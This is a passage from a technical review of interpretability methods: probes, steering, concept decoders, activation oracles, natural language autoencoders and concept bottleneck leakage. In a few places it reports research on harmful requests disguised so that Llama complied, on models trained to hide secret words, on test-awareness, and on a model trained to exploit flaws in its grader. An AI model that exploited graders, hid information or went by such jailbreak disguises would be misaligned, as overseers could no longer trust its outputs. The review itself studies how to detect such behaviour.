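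Selection has a built-in advantage in quality because the model wrote every candidate sentence without interference. The experiment also changed both the feature and the way of using it. Selecting sentences with the detection probe, or adding the prediction probe's direction to the activations, would have shown which change mattered.

Successful selection also doesn't show that the feature used for prediction is causal. The method changes the text, which affects what the model writes next, but it never directly alters an activation. A probe that only correlates with the outcome can therefore steer a model if it ranks the candidates well.

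### Predicting success without improving it

Adding directions worked less well in Kirin (2026), *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. A linear probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens. The test used only responses that had not yet stated an answer.

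The probe might have detected only how hard the questions were. On 1,164 new puzzles from the harder levels, it had an AUC of 0.683, while a predictor that used only confidence and facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps required, had an AUC of 0.681. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.734, but that gain could be due to chance.

Question difficulty can't fully explain the probe's success, because the probe also worked on pairs of answers to the same question. It scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, but a language model trained to make the same prediction from the visible text did so in 72%. The probe did well mainly on pairs in which the wrong answer would reach its conclusion sooner, so it may have picked up signs of haste that a reader could also see. On school mathematics problems and in a related model, the results for same-question pairs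 were not clearly better than chance.

Kirin then tried seven ways of turning probes into steering directions, including using a probe's own weights and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. None consistently made the model more successful. The most elaborate method, which used a small trained network to choose what to add, had a success rate of 47.9% on 12 tasks, compared with 45.8% for a random direction and 43.8% without steering.

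This is weak evidence that such directions have no effect, because most of the tests used 6 to 12 tasks, the changes to the activations were very small, and the directions came from older probes instead of the one that read the first 48 tokens. In a larger test, Kirin trained extra weights to link a direction to correct answers. Adding the direction changed the success rate on 90 questions by 0.8 percentage points (confidence interval −3.6 to 5.0).

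Probes were more useful for choosing among outputs. In one test, the model could decline to answer 30% of the time. Using a probe on the reasoning before the final answer line to decide when to decline raised accuracy on the remaining answers to 92.6%, compared with 88.4% using simple features such as length and confidence. In a test closer to sentence selection, a probe was used to choose two of six partial answers to continue after 80 tokens, then to choose between the two finished answers. This method answered 45.6% of questions correctly, compared with 40.6% for finishing three answers and using the probe to choose one. With only 180 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

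So the two studies are consistent. Selection can work with any accurate prediction, while adding a direction works only if later layers respond to it in a way that produces the intended behavior. The studies also had different goals. A model can usually comply with a request or refuse it, but it may be unable to solve a hard puzzle, and a feature that tracks the difficulty won't supply the missing step.

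### When a non-causal predictor is enough

A feature doesn't have to be causal to predict behavior on inputs like those used to fit the predictor. An ordinary probe was as good as any other method on familiar PriceTag prompts. An accurate forecast is enough for deciding which answers to trust or which candidate sentence to keep.

Shifted inputs make a feature worse at predicting behavior only if they break the link between the two. The Google DeepMind team's plain probe for users' harmful intent stayed accurate on new kinds of prompts, although nobody had chosen its direction for a causal role. The PriceTag probe failed when the currency sign changed, which hardly seems more drastic than disguising a harmful request in a new way. People therefore can't reliably judge whether a probe will still work by how different the inputs look to them.

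A small labelled sample of the new inputs is a better guide. With 20 right and 20 wrong answers, an AUC near 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to detect a drop from 0.955. Llama still answered 91% of the prompts with the other currency correctly, so finding 20 wrong answers would take about 220 prompts. This check covers only the shifts that someone thought to test. For other shifts, the results of Huang and colleagues favor predictors based on a causal variable, if the mechanism is already known.

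## What happens when features are trained to predict behavior?

SAE training favors features that reconstruct a model's activations, whether or not they help predict what the model writes. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained features for prediction instead. Their system compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second language model uses only that list to answer questions about the first. This use of a bottleneck comes from concept bottleneck models. If features that predict well are also easy to label, training for prediction should improve the labels too.

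### Sixteen concepts per token

The encoder reads the activation a of each token in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It scores 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 with the highest scores, and turns them back into a vector:

a′ = W · TopK(E a + b)

TopK sets all the other entries to zero. The decoder is a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights. It receives a′ and a question in words and writes an answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions.

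Huang and colleagues first trained both parts on web pages, cut into passages of three 16-token segments. Llama reads the first two segments, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle one, and the decoder predicts each token s of the last one:

L = −Σ log p(sₜ | earlier tokens of the last segment, concepts)

At this stage the concepts learn to predict the text of the web page rather than Llama's behavior. Llama's behavior mostly matches the text, because Llama also learned to predict such text, but it differs wherever Llama would get the text wrong. Training the concepts to match Llama's own probabilities worked slightly worse.

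They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its users, such as whether they are married. The answers come from behavior, since the dataset includes only conversations in which Llama's replies consistently reveal the assumption. They trained the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age. With at least 36 million tokens of web text, it was about as accurate on this task as LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder reads the full activations rather than the output of a bottleneck.

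### Label scores and the plateau

Huang and colleagues used simulation to score the labels of 400 random concepts. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the concepts had higher label scores than SAE features trained on the same text. With more data, SAEs with 50 active features per token scored higher, and the concepts' scores began to level off past about 100 million tokens.

To find the cause of the plateau, the researchers trained SAEs to preserve Llama's output probabilities instead of its activations. These SAEs levelled off too, which suggests that training on outputs causes the plateau. That objective may be too easy to satisfy, leaving little to learn from further data.

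When the researchers replaced the encoder with the best SAE, froze it, and trained only the decoder, the decoder answered the questions about gender and age poorly. The SAE's features may have good labels without predictive value, but this comparison can't establish that, because the original encoder was trained on a different objective and also together with its decoder. Freezing the original encoder and training a new decoder on it would show whether its concepts themselves are better predictors.

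SAE features did better in another test. The researchers added a direction for a known concept, such as "oceans", to Llama's activations and looked up the labels of the 16 best-matching features. For both dictionaries, these labels usually included a related one, but the SAE's labels named the concept itself more often.

### "Jeff" and "Luis"

In one test conversation, the system message states that the user has "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asks about warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The encoder reads only the activations for the user's question, so any information about gender must have reached those activations from the system message through attention. Huang and colleagues list two of the active concepts as relevant to inferring that the user is male. One is labelled as the token "Jeff" in names or geographical references and the other as the name "Luis", though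 neither name appears in the conversation.

The labels are at least incomplete, because the concepts are active on a passage that the labels don't cover. A language model wrote each label from the web passages that activated the concept most, and Paulo and colleagues found that this can make labels too narrow. For example, the label "Jeff" would be too narrow for a concept that responds to men in general but most strongly to men called Jeff.

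The labels could also be accurate when a concept is strongly active but misleading when it is weakly active. The encoder always passes on 16 concepts per token, even if none fits well, so "Jeff" may have been included only because other concepts fit even worse. Chance could also explain the two concepts, since a question of about ten tokens has up to 160 places for active concepts and someone picked out these two.

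To help separate these explanations, researchers could compare the concepts' activity on text about men with other names and on matching text about women. The example shows only that the two concepts were active. Removing them before the decoder answers would show whether it relies on them.

The decoder never receives the labels as input. A person who read only the labels might conclude that the user had mentioned someone called Jeff, while the decoder could have learned to use the same concept to infer that the user is a man.

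### Checking the decoder's answers

Huang and colleagues also tested the decoder on unusual behavior. They disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways that got Llama to comply, gave the decoder the activations from the prompt, and asked what the assistant was thinking about. For requests disguised as part of a dream, the decoder named the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. For requests spread over a word game, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the 16 concepts were missing important information.

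These rates don't measure how well the decoder predicts compliance. Llama complied in every case, so a decoder that always mentioned the harmful action would have scored 100%. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises, or harmful requests that Llama refused, would have revealed any false alarms.

In another test, Llama had to name a prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt supplied the answer as a secret hint. The decoder sometimes revealed that Llama had used the hint, and did so more often without the bottleneck, but anyone who read the prompt would also have seen the hint. Llama usually claimed to have used a clever trick. The prompt had told it to pretend that it had worked out the answer, however, so this claim may just show that it follows instructions.

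The test with injected concepts is more convincing because the text contains no clues about the concept. The user's message was only "Hi.", and the researchers added a direction for one of 58 concepts to its activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama did.

The labels can provide some support for an otherwise surprising answer. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it typically cited the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. The same label also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active on almost any prompt. Testing this would require comparing its activity on harmful and harmless requests.

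The decoder's account of why Llama treats 9.11 as greater than 9.9 has better support. The decoder's output mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. The causal evidence comes from earlier work, in which suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error.

### Descriptions in free text

Other systems do without a list of concepts. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million training examples, including questions about system prompts and the task of predicting nearby text. They insert an activation v by adding it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

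h → h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracles were tested on models fine-tuned to keep a secret, where the right answer is known. When the models had been trained to give hints about a word but never say it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, the oracle matched or beat the best method that doesn't use activations, which has the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

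Oracles often guess, and their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained without questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Like an SAE, the pair is trained to minimise reconstruction error. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

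In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that an accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A passport number similarly identifies a person without describing them.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced one specific claim at a time in descriptions of Qwen 2.5 7B's activations with a false alternative and checked whether reconstruction of the activations got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. The test misses many real dependencies. It detected only 28% in one control, but even at that rate, the true share of claims that matter would be under 10%.

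In experiments on artificial text with known facts, Dingeto found that the two models developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor relied on this wording far less. Real NLAs show little sign of such codes so far. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely hurt reconstruction for the Claude models, and reconstruction for Qwen also still worked after paraphrasing.

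### From descriptions to behavior

Because the reconstruction score can't show whether a claim is true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions by intervention. They edited a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two activations. In one case, a description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit" while writing a couplet. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and steering with the result worked about half the time.

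Such an edit might work only by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system message offered a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Claude along the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

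They also rewrote the prompts of 11 safety and ability tests to look more realistic. The share of descriptions suggesting that Claude thought it was being tested fell or stayed the same, even where Claude never mentioned a test. This is evidence that the measurement moves in the right direction, but it can't show whether the measurement is calibrated, because nobody can observe what Claude believes.

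Many claims about the input text are false. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Claims about the model's processing are harder to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The mention of dogs probably doesn't describe the model's computation, but nobody can rule that out.

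Descriptions with errors can still help generate hypotheses. In one audit, AI agents had to find out why a model had strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model had been trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents with an NLA could discover this without access to the training data, whereas giving agents an SAE did not reliably help.

### Does reading activations beat reading the text?

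An oracle can answer correctly by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and then reasoning about the prompt, a problem known as text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seem to add nothing beyond what the input text provides. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also expect a language model given the full input to do well on the tasks they use to score NLAs.

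Whether descriptions of a model's activations are more useful than the text itself depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3 8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the native language of an essay's author and the period of a book. Qwen was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. So Qwen's activations contained information that Qwen couldn't report, but a stronger model could infer the answers without them.

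Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning. An oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it read only the last activation. When it read the last 50, it scored 2.10, better than Qwen3 8B with the full text. On narrower tasks, oracles trained for them matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In an early trial, a model trained the same way on text instead of activations did about as well as an oracle, though the researchers don't consider this strong evidence.

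Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt seems especially hard. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, predicted these effects no better than a method that used only the transcript. The best evidence for reading activations comes from cases where the information isn't in the text, such as injected concepts and secrets learned in fine-tuning.

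### Forecasting an answer's activations

He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, forecast a model's activations before it writes anything. For each prompt, they had Qwen3.5 9B write four answers and averaged the activations over all of them. They then trained metamodels to predict this average from the activations on the prompt. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of always guessing the overall mean)

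The metamodels trained on 500,000 ordinary chat prompts. The other two columns are for kinds of prompts they had not seen.

| Metamodel | Ordinary chats | Prompts that elicit odd behavior | Prompts with strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| Small neural network | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.684 |

An accurate forecast of activations could still miss the behavior of interest. He and Jiralerspong therefore trained probes to detect behaviors such as deception in real answers, then applied them to the forecast activations. When the neural network made the forecasts, this method predicted behavior better than predicting it directly from the prompt's activations in all four groups of behaviors, though some gains were small. The metamodels may have had an advantage in data, because they had also learned from half a million chats, while the labelled examples came from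 only 1,596 training prompts.

Another model's activations predicted a model's answer activations nearly as well as its own did. With 100,000 training prompts, activations from the older Qwen2.5 7B predicted Qwen3.5's answer activations with an R² of 0.806, compared with 0.856 for Qwen3.5's own. For Gemma 4, the scores were 0.819 using Qwen2.5's activations and 0.846 using Gemma's own. The predictions therefore seem to depend mostly on what the prompt is about, which any capable model represents, and only a little on the particular model.

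### A trained reader of text

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a copy of a reasoning model to predict the original model's behavior from one finished response, including the chain of thought. This behavior forecaster predicts how likely the original model is to give the same answer again, or how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. To get the correct values, they ran the original model ten times on each version of a prompt.

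For Qwen3.5 2B, the forecaster's predictions about removed parts had a rank correlation of 0.653 with the measured effects, compared with 0.522 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.417 for GPT-5.4 reading the same responses. For repeated answers, the correlations were 0.740 for the forecaster, 0.267 for Claude and 0.224 for GPT-5.4. Claude and GPT-5.4 had no training on these tasks, so the gap mostly reflects the benefit of training. On a related task, predicting whether a hint had changed the answer of another model, OLMo 3 7B, the forecaster scored only slightly higher than Claude (0.800 and 0.768).

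Levy and colleagues also varied the forecaster for OLMo:

| Forecaster | Removed parts | Repeated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| Without the chain of thought | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Random starting weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Model frozen, only the output head trained | 0.245 | 0.475 |

The paper states that removing the chain of thought hurts both tasks substantially, but the table supports this only for repeated answers. For removed parts, the prompt and the answer are almost enough without it.

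The frozen version comes closest to reading OLMo's own activations, and it did much worse than the full version on both tasks. Adapting the reader to the task therefore mattered more than access to the original activations. Levy and colleagues also conclude that the forecaster must start from the weights of the model it forecasts. But they compared those weights only with random ones, so another pretrained model's weights might have worked equally well.

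The forecaster transferred poorly to new kinds of questions. When it was trained on two datasets and tested on a third, its correlation for repeated answers was between 0.005 and 0.242, depending on the dataset. After up to about 600 training steps on the new dataset, the correlation rose to between 0.193 and 0.539.

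## Do concepts work as labelled in concept bottleneck models?

In Predictive Concept Decoders, the concepts got their labels only after training. A concept bottleneck model starts from the labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained image classifiers that predict a fixed list of concepts and then compute the answer from those predictions alone:

photo x → concepts ĉ = g(x) → answer ŷ = f(ĉ)

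One of their tasks is to identify birds in a dataset of 11,788 photos of 200 species. The 112 yes-or-no concepts include wing colors and beak shapes. If the model fails to detect a crow's black wings, a person can set that concept to 1, and f computes a new answer.

Concepts should match their labels more reliably in concept bottleneck models than almost anywhere else. Unlike with SAE features, researchers choose the labels in advance, train each concept to match its label, and have the model compute its answer from the concepts alone.

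Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. One of these, joint training, minimises the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss, so a small λ puts most of the weight on the answer.

| Training | What f learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished g | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Predictions of g, trained at the same time | 19.9% | 3.1% |
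| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The concept error in the bottom row comes from linear probes on the ordinary network. A researcher who looked for these concepts after training would have read them much less accurately.

Correcting a concept changes the model's estimate and not the bird, so the correction has a causal effect only within the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. Swelling might accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's estimate of the swelling could still make the grade more accurate.

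Koh and colleagues gave every photo of a bird species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow photo is labelled as having black wings, even if the wings are out of view. A model can therefore predict the wing color label correctly by recognising the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

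### Extra information in a score

Most of these models pass on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. Leakage occurs when that score carries information beyond the labelled concept. Suppose a model has only the concept "black wings" and must tell crows, ravens and gulls apart.

| Bird | Black wings? | Score | Answer | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.95 | crow | crow |
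| Raven | 1 | 0.75 | raven | crow |
| Gull | 0 | 0.05 | gull | gull |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the concept prediction is correct for every bird. But the model has also learned to give ravens a lower score than crows, and even a linear f can use the difference. For example, if the score is s and the logits are 0 for gull, 10s − 5 for raven and 30s − 22 for crow, the model predicts "raven" when s is between 0.5 and 0.85 and "crow" when s is higher.

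Now a person confirms that the raven's wings are black and sets the score to 1. The model then wrongly changes its answer from "raven" to "crow". If the three species are equally common, correcting every score this way lowers accuracy from 100% to 67%, the best anyone could do from wing color alone. The person's correction was true, but it erased information in the score that the label doesn't describe.

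In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using only the true concepts. By that definition, leakage here is 33 percentage points. To reduce it, they let each concept influence only certain answers. "T-shirt", for example, depends only on the concept "tops". This prevents leakage through irrelevant concepts, but it wouldn't help with the raven, because wing color is a legitimate reason to answer either "raven" or "crow".

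### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information. I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Their concepts-task leakage score compares the predicted concept ĉ with the true concept c:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

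With three equally common species, H(y) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The leaky score identifies the species, so it provides all 1.58 bits, while the true wing color provides 0.92. CTL is (1.58 − 0.92) / 1.58, or 0.42. A second score, for interconcept leakage, similarly measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about one another than the true concepts do.

Ordinary accuracy can completely fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy on three artificial datasets. They then replaced all of each model's concepts with the true values. The right-hand column shows how far each model's accuracy then fell short of that of a reference answer part trained on true concepts.

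| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0 / 30.1 points |
| dSprites | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0 / 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0 / 67.4 points |

Both 3dshapes models seemed perfect. When all their concepts were set to the true values, one stayed perfect, but the other was right only about a third of the time.

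A large shortfall is good evidence of leakage, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out, partly because accuracy changes only if the model's top answer changes. If the bird model also had a concept for tail shape, it might still recognise the raven after the correction, and the leak in "black wings" would go unnoticed.

Corrections can also work because of leakage. Concept embedding models represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Parisini and colleagues point out that because training includes random corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector matches the true label. Selecting that vector then improves the answer partly because of this extra information. They found this pattern in two of five datasets, including the bird dataset. Earlier work had shown that such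 models identify birds about equally well after researchers remove up to 90% of the concepts, so their accuracy can't depend much on the labelled meanings.

Across eight datasets or variants, CTL correlated with the shortfall after correction, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. CTL was also close to zero for models that pass on only 0 or 1, which cannot leak in this way. The correlations are encouraging, but they can't show how well CTL detects the leaks that corrections miss.

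Leakage was usually higher when the concept list was incomplete (14 of 15 comparisons) or when f was too simple for the task (7 of 9). In both cases, the model can reduce its loss by storing the missing information in the scores. Putting more weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

### Concepts labelled by other models

Expert labels are expensive, so many newer concept bottleneck models get their labels from foundation models that relate images to text. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared several of these bottleneck models with one trained on expert labels. The table covers one of them, the label-free model, which learns from the similarity between an image and a description of the concept.

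| Task | Answer F1, expert / label-free | Concept score, expert / label-free |
|---|---|---|
| Find a red pill shape | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.31 |
| Classify celebrities by gender | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.41 |
| Identify birds | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.91 / 0.25 |

The label-free model gave about equally good answers using much worse concepts. (Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as an AUC. An average AUC of 0.25 would mean that the model tends to rank images backwards, so the numbers may be areas under a precision-recall curve, for which guessing scores only as much as the concept's frequency. Higher is better in either case.)

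Leakage explains only part of this. Debole and colleagues measured it by taking the concepts least related to the answer and checking whether their predicted values revealed more about the answer than their true values did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label-free model's leakage was 0.64 on the shapes, compared with 0.18 for the expert-labelled model, and 0.53 on the celebrities, compared with 0.41. On the birds it was only 0.01, compared with 0.10.

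Both this measure and CTL count only extra information about the answer. If a model swapped two concepts that were equally informative about the species, neither measure would show leakage, although both labels would be wrong. A low leakage score is therefore useful only alongside high concept accuracy.

Better labels did lead to better concepts. On the birds, one foundation model's labels closely matched the experts', with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. The bottleneck model trained on those labels had a concept score of 0.79, though its F1 for species was only 0.60. Someone choosing between the two foundation-model versions by their species predictions alone would have picked the one with far worse concepts.

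### A defense of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are rarely complete. For instance, the concept "tops" covers both T-shirts and pullovers, so a model that used only the true concepts would have to guess between them. Few people would choose that model over a more accurate one.

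The paper proposes allowing extra information but keeping it separate from whatever a correction changes. It calls leakage benign if two conditions hold. Let X be the input, Y the answer, C the true concepts, Ĉ the predicted concepts, and R a residual, the part of the representation that corrections don't change. A vertical bar means "given that one knows".

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

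Localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, other Ĉ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | other C)

Sufficiency requires the residual to contain all the information in the photo that is relevant to the answer but missing from the concepts. Localisation requires the information about a concept to be in that concept's own slot. In the crow example, the slot for "black wings" would contain only the wing color, and a separate number would distinguish ravens from crows. Setting the wing color to 1 would then leave the model's evidence for "raven" intact.

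Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding an endpoint loss, which is the answer loss when all the concepts are set to their true values. Under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. Localisation is harder to train for directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected slot is simpler than storing the same information twice.

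The main experiment used 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A model with those concepts and 500 unlabelled units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the extra units. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939, and relied on similar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in f for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, while two training runs of the model without extra units shared 4.45. When the larger model was trained without the endpoint loss, the overlap fell to 2.0.

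In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga assigned each concept to a neuron in an ordinary network and trained the network with the endpoint loss but no concept loss. Correcting those neurons improved the network's answers, but they detected their concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81, clearly worse than normal bottleneck concepts do. Passing a correction test is therefore weaker evidence that a model's labels are accurate if the model was trained on corrections.

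Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that the two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because they describe what information the concepts and residual hold, not how f uses it.

### Correcting only some concepts

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gap can be serious. In an invented example that meets the conditions of the paper's theorem, a model estimates a bird's weight from the concept "black wings" and a residual that has come to encode the bill. The four kinds of bird are equally common.

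| | Light bill | Heavy bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pale wings | 100 g | 900 g |
| Black wings | 910 g | 110 g |

In 1% of photos, poor light makes the model misread both the wings and the bill. For example, a bird with black wings and a heavy bill weighs 110 g, but the model labels it as having pale wings and a light bill and estimates 100 g. If a person then corrects only the wing label, the model combines black wings with a light bill and estimates 910 g. The error grows from 10 g to 800 g, and the same happens with the other three kinds of bird. The mean squared error over all photos rises from 0.01 × 10² = 1 to 0.01 × 800² = 6,400.

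Localisation holds exactly in this case, and sufficiency nearly does. The wing color leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the weight, and the residual removes 0.92 bits of it. Making misreadings rarer would bring sufficiency arbitrarily close to perfect, but a wider gap between the weights could still make the harm arbitrarily large. The theorem states this result in general.

The theorem measures harm by squared error, which has no upper limit. If the task were to name the kind of bird, this correction would not add an error, because the model was already wrong before the correction.

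Verghese and colleagues are more concerned with what happens when a person corrects only a few of many concepts. The endpoint loss covers only the case where every concept is correct. They therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalizes any single correction that makes the answer worse:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

During training, they pick a random set of concepts to correct and then one more. They don't let this loss change the concept predictions, so the model can reduce it only by changing the residual and f.

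They first tested this on artificial data with five known concepts, where they could try every order of correcting the concepts. With neither loss, 84% of the orders made the answers worse at some point. The endpoint loss made correcting all five concepts helpful on average, but correcting only some of them could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the greatest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

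For the bird photos, they trained models on 80 sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the answer loss by 0.0198 on average without the endpoint or monotonic loss, but lowered it by 0.0019 with the endpoint loss. The table shows the effect of adding the monotonic loss.

| | Endpoint loss | Endpoint and monotonic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest partial harm, average | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
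| Orders with a harmful stage | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

The fix barely reduces accuracy, but about half of the orders still include a harmful stage. Concept error also remains above the 0.1410 of models trained with neither loss, so making corrections work better has made the concepts slightly less accurate.

The figure of 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss exceeds its starting value at any of up to 49 intermediate stages, however slightly. If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for such classifiers, a model that gets 22% of photos wrong has an average loss of at least 0.15 (0.22 × ln 2), and a rise of 0.0054 is less than 4% of that. But these are averages over many photos, and the loss on a single photo could rise much more. The order was also random, whereas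 a person would probably start with the concepts that look wrong or matter most.

Harm was greater when the 50 concepts explained less about the species. This is a problem for the defense of leakage, because incomplete concept lists are the reason for allowing it.

### Bottlenecks in language models

Leakage also affects models that read text. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) built classifiers for news articles, some with images. Early in one model's training, the concept "athletic performance" was most active on sports articles, as it should be. But its activity also differed clearly between articles about food, music and technology, so the model could use it to tell those topics apart.

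Moreau and colleagues added a penalty for leakage and a more flexible f. On articles with images, this reduced CTL to 0.005, compared with 0.388 for a label-free model, while accuracy was 97.7% instead of 98.1%. When they replaced predicted concepts with the reference values, theirs was the only one of four models that kept improving, and one of the others became less accurate. However, the reference values are a weak point because a language model proposed the concepts and other models scored each article by its similarity to them. Low leakage therefore means only that the predictions add little to these scores, which may not match the labels either.

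The largest example is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). It has over 33,000 labelled concepts just before the step that produces the logits, plus an unlabelled channel for information the concepts don't capture. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from these parts, and a user can steer the model by amplifying or suppressing a concept. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

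Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller versions across three orders of magnitude of compute. With more compute, the models predicted concepts more accurately, relied on them for more of the output, and separated labelled from unlabelled information more cleanly. These results count against the idea that larger models must be harder to interpret. But an exact sum doesn't show that a concept contributes only what its label says. In the crow example, the logits are also an exact function of one labelled concept, yet the label doesn't explain why the model answered "raven".

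### Features found after training

An SAE feature can leak in the same way as a bottleneck concept, because its exact activation strength may carry information that its label leaves out. The detection test treats a feature as either active or inactive, so it would miss this information, just as concept accuracy misses the difference between 0.75 and 0.95. Espinosa Zarlenga likens localisation to the goal of finding features that each respond to a single concept, and sees steering with such features as a use of benign leakage.

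If that comparison is right, the warning about partial corrections also applies to steering. Steering usually changes one feature and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, which can produce an unnatural combination like the black wings and misread bill.

The measures of leakage are harder to apply to SAE features. CTL needs a true value for the concept, and an SAE feature has none until someone decides what the feature represents. If a feature labelled "black wings" is more active on crows than on ravens, a researcher can rewrite the label to include that difference. The same pattern is a fault in a bottleneck model, because there the label came first.

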